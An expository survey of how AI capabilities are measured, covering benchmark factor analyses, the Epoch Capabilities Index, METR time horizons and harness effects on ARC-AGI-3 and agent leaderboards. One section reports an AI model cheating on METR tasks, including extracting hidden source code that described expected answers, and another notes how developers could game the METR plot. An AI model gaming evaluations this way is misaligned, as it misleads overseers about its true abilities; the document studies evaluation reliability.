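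Ho and colleagues don't believe that one number fully describes a model. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham at Epoch AI separately analyzed nearly the same data and found a second dimension, which he named "Claudiness" and which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

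The method also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting a benchmark in half and entering the halves separately would double the weight of its questions. The collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, since few models had scored well enough to show where the curve rises. Many of the scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models.

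Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning, at 150. By mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It now uses a Bayesian form of the statistical model, which carries uncertainty through to the results. An AI model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a value. Developers often choose which results to publish, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI's *FAQ* still warns that the index will overestimate models optimised for particular benchmarks.

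A model with a given ECI value can score very differently on different benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning, has an ECI of about 142. In Epoch AI's data it scores 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. A single scale can account for that gap because FrontierMath is harder. It fits less well when a model is unusually good at one subject, so Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. These keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimate each model's capability from its scores in that field alone.

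The size of a difference on the index is harder to interpret than the order of the models. Ho and colleagues found that leading models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. The post *General capability* objects that the scale's intervals come from modelling assumptions, much as a gain of 15 IQ points need not be the same increase in intelligence at every level. Stretching the upper part of the scale and adjusting the curves to match would leave the predicted scores and the order of the models unchanged, but it would make the apparent acceleration larger. After 2024, models passed harder benchmarks sooner, but the claim that ability grew about twice as fast depends on the choice of curve as well as on the data.

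### Whether the general factor is model size

Ryan Kearns suspected that the general ability found in studies like Ilić and Gignac's was really the models' number of parameters. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), he analyzed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose operators ran thousands of open models with the same software. His data covered 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes parsing logical formulas and detecting sarcasm. Because these subtasks all belong to one multiple-choice benchmark, agreement among their scores is less surprising than agreement among separate benchmarks.

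Parallel analysis suggested five factors. In an ordinary factor model, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and the logarithm of model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns removed the part of each subtask's scores that model size alone could predict, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for part of the agreement but leaves much of it unexplained.

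He then built what he named the structured capabilities model. It assumes that size influences several capabilities, and that these capabilities, together with an error specific to each subtask, produce the scores. In a simplified form,

capability k of model m = w_k log(n_m) + remainder,

where n_m is the number of parameters and w_k is how strongly size affects that capability. Before fitting the model, Kearns corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds. This makes the relation between size and score S-shaped rather than straight, as earlier work on scaling had found it to be.

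The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns associates the first with simple counting and parsing, the second with reasoning and everyday understanding, and the third with keeping track of changes over many steps, an ability found mostly in the largest models. He concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by model size.

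Kearns's own comparisons suggest another explanation. When he converted the scores to log-odds but left size out of the model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before, so the conversion alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. Larger models may also score higher because they are more able, in which case a real general ability would increase with size too. Kearns acknowledges that his data cannot support causal claims.

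To test whether the capabilities he estimated generalise, Kearns withheld one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld subtask to learn how those scores depend on the capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. He compared his predictions with those of observational scaling laws, a method that summarises the scores by principal components (the directions in which they vary most) without allowing for measurement error.

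| Method | Average squared error on the withheld scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One subtask, working out when somebody could have done something, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two averages. Predictions from model size alone, however, had about three times the error of the structured model's predictions, so scores on the other subtasks contain information about a model that its number of parameters does not.

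### Release dates and economic benchmarks

Most companies do not disclose the size of their leading models, so Zhu looked at release dates instead. The data came from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model on its leaderboard under a single harness. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard had enough results on twelve benchmarks for 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The four economic benchmarks were GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line), and two customer-service tests from the tau-bench family. The main findings rest on the 96 configurations that had results on all twelve benchmarks.

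Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. The usual rules for choosing the number of factors supported keeping one, but a single factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first was. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Release date explained about half of the variance in models' scores on this factor (R² 0.505).

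Removing the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicted lowered the first factor's share to 59.6%. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points for the drop and reports the result, 14.9, as a failure. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, and this uncertainty matters more than the missed threshold. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models have better training. For somebody choosing between models released in the same month, what remains after the adjustment is probably more relevant than the raw factor.

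Zhu then tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something the other benchmarks don't. The structural test looked for a separate economic factor after the adjustment for date. It found none, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that chance could produce in a table of this size. The four economic benchmarks grouped together in the three-factor solution, but no rule for choosing the number of factors supported extracting three.

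In the predictive test, Zhu forecast a hidden economic benchmark from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors estimated from them. Zhu re-estimated the factors for each part of the test so that the hidden scores could not influence them. Compared with the average, the three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), which raised the explained variance from 77% to 81%.

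The two tests can disagree because a second dimension may be too weak for the structural test to distinguish from chance in 96 rows, yet still improve a forecast slightly. The improvement doesn't show that the extra dimension is economic, because using three factors also improved forecasts of the other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. And when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. To find out whether economic tests add information that academic tests lack, one would have to hide all four at once.

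The improvement appeared under linear methods, which add up weighted predictors, but the single average did better under tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by a series of thresholds. Zhu prefers the linear results because those methods had lower errors overall, but the plan had not specified a method. The table therefore gives modest evidence for more than one dimension and strong evidence that a simple average captures most of the differences. That strong evidence does not extend to the first factor in Zhu's three-factor solution, which alone explained only 11% of the variance in the hidden scores.

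### How many abilities a table contains

Researchers who apply similar methods to different score tables find different numbers of factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks.

| Study | Table | Rule for keeping factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
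| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 subtasks | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |

Some of the spread comes from the rule used to decide how many factors to keep, since Kaiser's rule tends to keep more than parallel analysis. The choice of tasks probably matters too. Maimon and colleagues included summaries, dialogue, legal documents and ethical judgements, which current leaderboards for leading models largely leave out. They found that two question-answering tests fell on different factors, GPQA on one for graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA on one for understanding long documents. They also describe two models with nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but very different profiles across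 the eight factors. A user who needs only one of the skills could not see that difference from a single rating.

Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the correct number. Different sets of eight factors can also reproduce the table's correlations equally well, just as one can describe a position on a map by north and east or by two diagonal directions. Researchers choose a set that is easy to interpret and then name the factors, in this case with help from language models.

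A strong general factor also describes only the kinds of test in the table, and a new kind of test may fall outside it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Results on the image version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though with so few models the true correlation could be considerably higher.

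ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts from what the items demand rather than from correlations between scores. A language model uses written scales to rate how much each item depends on abilities such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge. Evaluators then look at how the tested model's success rate falls as each demand rises. One model might solve most items that need little specialist knowledge but few that need a lot, however simple the reasoning. Its average score could equal that of a model that has the knowledge but reasons poorly. Their profiles would still differ, and a user could compare those profiles with the demands of a new task.

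The abilities in such a profile keep their definitions when someone adds models to the table, whereas factors can change. But the profile is accurate only if the ratings are right. An item that looks demanding may be easy for a model that saw it in training, and the model's profile would then overstate its reasoning.

### Item difficulty across languages

A common scale is only useful if items keep their difficulty across groups of test-takers and settings, which is part of measurement invariance. Researchers can check this with translated benchmarks, because the same models can answer the same items in several languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about a hundred models on MGSM, which has 250 grade-school mathematics problems in eleven languages, and on 400 knowledge questions from Global MMLU in seven languages.

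They estimated item difficulties separately for each language, and the order of difficulty agreed moderately across languages. On MGSM, agreement was 0.544 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation was 0.718 between German and Russian but only 0.190 between French and Telugu. More complex item response models also estimate how sharply an item separates strong AI models from weak ones, and these estimates agreed much less across languages than the difficulty estimates did.

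A language can be harder for models overall without distorting the comparison of items. To account for overall difficulty, Dhar and colleagues aligned each language's scale with the English one, using the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks. They then checked whether the remaining items had become harder or easier than the overall difference would predict. On average, 48.3% of the MGSM items and 31.8% of the MMLU items had shifted significantly, and in Swahili 69% of the MMLU items had. Across both benchmarks, the average shift was large enough to change a 50% chance of success by about 22 percentage points.

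The ranking of models was much more stable than the difficulty of individual items. When Dhar and colleagues chose half of the MGSM items by their difficulty in one language and used them to rank new models in another, the rank correlation with the full test was typically 0.949. On MMLU it was 0.877. Some items become harder in another language and others easier, and these shifts can partly cancel out in an average over many items. A translated benchmark may therefore still show which of two models is better in Swahili, but a model's score on a particular set of items in English poorly predicts its score on the same items in Swahili. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to translation.

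### Why a table from one harness cannot show the effect of context

Dhar and colleagues could detect these shifts because the same models were tested in every language. In Zhu's table, every model was run with the same harness, which makes the comparison fairer but means the harness's effect can't be estimated from the table.

If a harness handles files badly and lowers every model's log-odds of success on a coding benchmark by 1, an item response model would estimate the benchmark to be 1 unit harder. A factor analysis of log-odds would give the same correlations, loadings and first factor's share of the variance as with a better harness, because standardising a column subtracts its average.

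If the harness suits one developer's models and raises their log-odds by 1 on every benchmark, their estimated ability would also rise by 1, and the table would look the same as if those models were more able. An advantage limited to coding benchmarks could appear as a second factor that resembles a coding skill. The better-than-predicted results of Claude models on SWE-bench Verified could come from training, a harness that suits them, or both.

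Combining scores from many harnesses, as Ho and colleagues did for part of their data, does not solve the problem by itself. If each developer tests its own models in its own harness, model and harness change together, and readers cannot tell from the scores which one caused a difference. Separating their effects requires results for the same model in at least two harnesses.

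## Converting scores into human working time

A score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the table of results it was calculated from. METR's time horizon is the most developed attempt to express scores in a unit that people already understand. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. By METR's estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

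The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long list of short jobs also doesn't count as a long task, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### How METR estimates a horizon

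METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The human time for each task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successes after one hour and four hours would give a human time of two hours.

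For the model, METR first chooses a harness on a small set of development tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits the curve

log-odds of success = a − b log₂(t),

where t is the human time in minutes. A more able model has a higher a, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm to base 2 rises by 1 whenever the time doubles, so each doubling lowers the log-odds by b. This is an item response model with human time in place of an estimated item difficulty. Like other scores, the horizon belongs to the model and its harness together.

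At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero. That makes log₂(t) equal to a/b, and the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and b is 0.6. Then a is 0.6 × log₂(320), or 4.993. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Solving 4.993 − 0.6 log₂(t) = 1.386 gives log₂(t) = 6.01, so the 80% horizon is about 65 minutes.

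These numbers are illustrative, but the gap is similar to those in METR's published results. tdo (2025) quotes METR's August 2025 figures for two OpenAI models in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 320 minutes | 65 minutes | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |

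The ratio depends only on b. If b were 0.3, the 80% horizon would be about 25 times shorter than the 50% horizon. With b at 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of more than five hours would have a 99% horizon of about a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%.

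A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can have very different chances on individual tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning it after a failure would therefore help much less than if every task had a 50% chance of success.

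The S-shaped curve is a convenient choice rather than a theory of how models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical problems and also tried a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. According to the paper, those horizons summarize one benchmark and would change with the people timed and the kind of task.

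### Whether equal gains in time are equal gains in ability

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. As a baseline, they used a version of METR's formula in which all the systems share one value of b, because it predicted new results better than the original on 11 of 12 measures.

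They then replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve joined together from simple pieces:

log-odds of success = a − b f(log₂ t).

The function f can curve but never decreases. It is the same for all 26 systems, so it describes how human time converts into difficulty for AI in general. METR researchers had tried splines before without improving on the simpler formula, probably because they fitted a separate curve to each system.

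Nguyen and Fithian's second model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Each task's difficulty is f(log₂ t) plus one adjustment for its family of similar tasks and another for the task itself. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs on a task to have the same outcome. If runs were independent, the baseline would predict that all of a system's runs on a task agree about 60% of the time. They agreed 83% of the time, so six runs on one task provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks.

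To check whether the spline also predicts new results better, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. They scored the predictions with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probabilities. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the system succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. Other scores they used depended only on where a model placed the 50% or 80% horizon.

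Both new models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 combinations of four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest ones, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The reanalysis therefore changes the earlier part of the trend more than the estimates for the best systems in the data.

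That history changes because f is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat range, tasks that take people much longer are barely harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same size on METR's chart.

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.1 between 3 and 30 minutes, and by 0.6 between 30 minutes and 5 hours. A tenfold increase in time is about 3.3 doublings. To move its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes, a system needs to raise its log-odds by only 0.33, which would raise its success rate on three-minute tasks from 50% to 58%. Moving the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires an increase of 2, which would raise its success rate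 on half-hour tasks from 50% to 88%.

### Two plots for checking the conversion

Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots that would reveal such problems in any suite that converts scores into an outside unit. The time-to-difficulty plot has one point per task, with human time on the horizontal axis and estimated difficulty for AI on the vertical axis. A curve, f, runs through the points, inside a band that shows how widely difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. A dashed line marks the slope at which human time explains as much of the variation in difficulty as it leaves unexplained. Where f is flatter than this line, human time predicts difficulty poorly. Where the slope of f changes, equal multiples of time no longer correspond to equal steps in difficulty.

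The conditional success plot shows AI systems' chance of success against their release dates, with one curve for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If the time a task takes humans predicts success well, the curves are far apart, because a system that usually manages four-minute tasks will struggle much more with four-hour ones. In METR's data, the curves for 4 and 15 minutes are close together. Systems with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have similar chances of success at any given task length.

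The second model estimates each system's ability, a, without converting it into minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these estimates with two constants, the results coincidentally matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² 0.996), and more closely than the second model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks even where its figures in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth it shows.

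The time horizon depends on the assumptions that METR's tasks represent real work, that one number per system and one per task are enough, and that human time means the same thing across tasks. Most of its critics dispute one of these assumptions.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a horizon

Fitting the curve requires scoring every run as a success or a failure, which is hard when a model cheats. In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same type of harness. METR counts an attempt to improve the result as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

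| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This suits an employer who needs the work done as specified, but it probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can satisfy the scoring program by any means. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this strong.

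METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the prompt and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two harnesses could produce different horizons even under the same scoring rule. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

### Few long tasks and estimated human times

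Even without cheating, the estimates become less certain as models improve. METR can locate the point where success falls to 50% only if the model fails some tasks and completes others, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the model's 12-hour horizon. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In January 2026 METR had already raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

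With so few tasks, a single result can change the horizon a lot. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that an earlier version of the suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. If those 14 alone determined the curve and b were 0.6, solving eight of them instead of seven would lengthen a model's horizon by about 40%. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning tasks, which AI companies train their models to do anyway. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon without improving the model at other work of the same length.

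The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had too few successful attempts or no valid ones. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that this happens more often with long tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR thinks its times are probably too long for professionals who know a project well, because its contractors start each task with little background, like new hires or freelancers.

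Errors in human time affect some claims more than others. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. If the times were too long only for long tasks, recent progress would look faster than it was. The second error is more worrying because METR relies most on estimates for long tasks.

### Whether horizons carry over to other work

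In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but rejected measuring their difficulty by human time. He also rejected claims about work beyond software. His first objection now looks too strong for METR's suite, because Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts the tasks' difficulty for AI well overall, except for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes.

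The objection about other kinds of work has more support. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found that horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed, and it expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. For questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to whether models succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that also found a weak relation across a broad range of tasks from the labour market. Models may still be improving in such fields, but a horizon in minutes would be a poor way to describe their progress.

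Witkin mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic even as software work. A program can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require the model to conserve a scarce resource. METR listed these differences in its original paper. It accepts that its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work, and it found that models did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It therefore denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI can do a professional's daily work.

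Some forecasters ignore this caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and argues that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He also says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR had not measured these horizons itself.

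The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one of METR's later measures, the "expenditure horizon", which uses money instead of working time. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The method gives credit for partial progress and includes the cost of computing, but so far METR has applied it to only one project, and the estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

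METR used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, including a budget-limited version of the same contest and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks, whose human times METR estimated, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Nguyen and Fithian had warned that the conversion from human time to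 difficulty could become flat or steep again beyond the lengths they studied, so it needs to be checked on the longer tasks before anyone compares a gain in days with an earlier gain in hours.

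## Experiments that change the test setting and keep the model fixed

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of ARC-AGI-3 tasks in two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7% in the first and 99.9% in the second. Because the model was the same both times, the setting must account for nearly all of the gap.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so 62.7% is not simply the share of levels that Astra completed. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarised the conversation when it grew too long (compaction).

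| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. The harness changes the score by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort.

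OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, when it investigated the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old moves. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own model and reported only the joint effect of the two changes, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its findings.

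### What each ARC-AGI-3 score supports

Readers can use the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models run through the same minimal interface, and the 99.9% score to estimate how well Astra can play these games when a developer uses OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize does not treat either score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of the real world lacks.

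Comparing two models can be misleading when their scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on a technology news site, traces a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement, but 37 points of the gap in the popular comparison came from the change of harness rather than the new model.

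The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has a similar problem. It compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI obtained the 38.3% on the public games, which seem to be easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them in the official harness, against 7.8% in the official results. The two scores therefore come from different tasks as well as different harnesses.

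François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, would exclude harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to all of a developer's customers. In a reply to OpenAI's results, he told The Decoder's readers that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but he thinks this is tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

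Giving every model the same harness doesn't easily solve the parity issue, because the same harness can affect models' scores differently. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning as a conversation goes on. A harness that discards this reasoning may put them at a greater disadvantage than a model trained to write everything down. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3, so other models' low scores under the Standard harness may be equally weak evidence of what they could do under a different one.

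ARC Prize also tested a third setting, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### Dividing the variation among models, tasks and harnesses

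A single comparison like this one can't show how often a change of harness would reorder the models on a leaderboard. To measure that, researchers need many models, tasks and harnesses, and a way to estimate how much of the variation in results comes from each. Lee Cronbach, who had co-written the 1955 paper on construct validity, developed such a method with colleagues in the early 1970s, called generalizability theory. They developed it for tests of people, where the score may depend on the questions, the examiner and the day.

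Hardy and colleagues applied it to 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks. Their model for a single benchmark is

log-odds of success = baseline + task + model + harness + (model × task) + (harness × task) + (model × harness).

The first terms after the baseline describe how easy the task is, how capable the model is and how much the harness helps all models. The products are interactions. A positive model × harness term means that the model does better in that harness than one would expect from the separate model and harness terms. The method estimates a variance for each kind of term. A variance near zero for model × harness would mean that all models gain about equally from a good harness.

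These variances count as signal or noise depending on the question. A company choosing a finished product is buying the model and harness together, so a lucky fit between them counts as signal. A researcher ranking the models themselves has to treat the same fit as an error, because it would disappear in another harness. A harness that helps all models equally does not change the researcher's ranking.

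For a ranking of models, Hardy and colleagues calculate reliability as

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/T + V_MH/H + V_e/(T × H)).

V_M is the variance among models, V_MT is the variance of the model × task terms, and V_MH is the variance of the model × harness terms. V_e is the residual variance, which contains chance and anything specific to one model on one task in one harness. T is the number of tasks and H is the number of harnesses in which every model runs. R ranges from 0, when the ranking is all error, to 1, when it has no error. It equals the squared correlation between the models' measured standing and the standing they would have over all similar tasks and harnesses.

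Suppose a benchmark has V_M = 1, V_MT = 1, V_MH = 0.5 and V_e = 3.29. The log-odds scale fixes V_e at π²/3.

| Tasks | Harnesses | Denominator | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.033 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.016 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1 + 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 + 0.02 + 0.125 + 0.016 | 0.86 |

An evaluator with 50 tasks in two harnesses could double the number of runs by adding either 50 tasks or two harnesses. The extra tasks would raise the reliability by about 0.02 and the extra harnesses by 0.09. No number of extra tasks would reduce the 0.25, because each new task would run in the same two harnesses, which would still favour the same models.

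The same benchmark would rank finished systems much more reliably. If the harness variance is 0.3 and the harness × task variance is 1, the signal is 1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.8, because differences between harnesses now count too. The error on 50 tasks is (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50, or about 0.11, so the reliability is 0.94.

### How reliable current agent leaderboards are

Hardy and colleagues found a gap of this kind on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which supplied most of their data. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests website use, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

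They also estimated how closely the model rankings from two harnesses would match if both used the same tasks. In the worked example, that agreement would be 0.64. On the real benchmarks, it ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. At the low end, changing the harness could easily change which model ranks first.

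These estimates are imprecise, even though they are reported to three decimal places. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web's agreement runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Many combinations of model and harness were also missing. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 models and two harnesses gave only 14 pairings, so only one model ran in both. The statistical model can still estimate the interaction there, but the estimate relies on prior assumptions and the other data.

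The choice of harnesses also matters. Eight of the nine benchmarks shared one general harness, and seven of those eight each had at least one harness of its own. The comparison is therefore often between a general harness and a specialised one, and two general harnesses might agree more.

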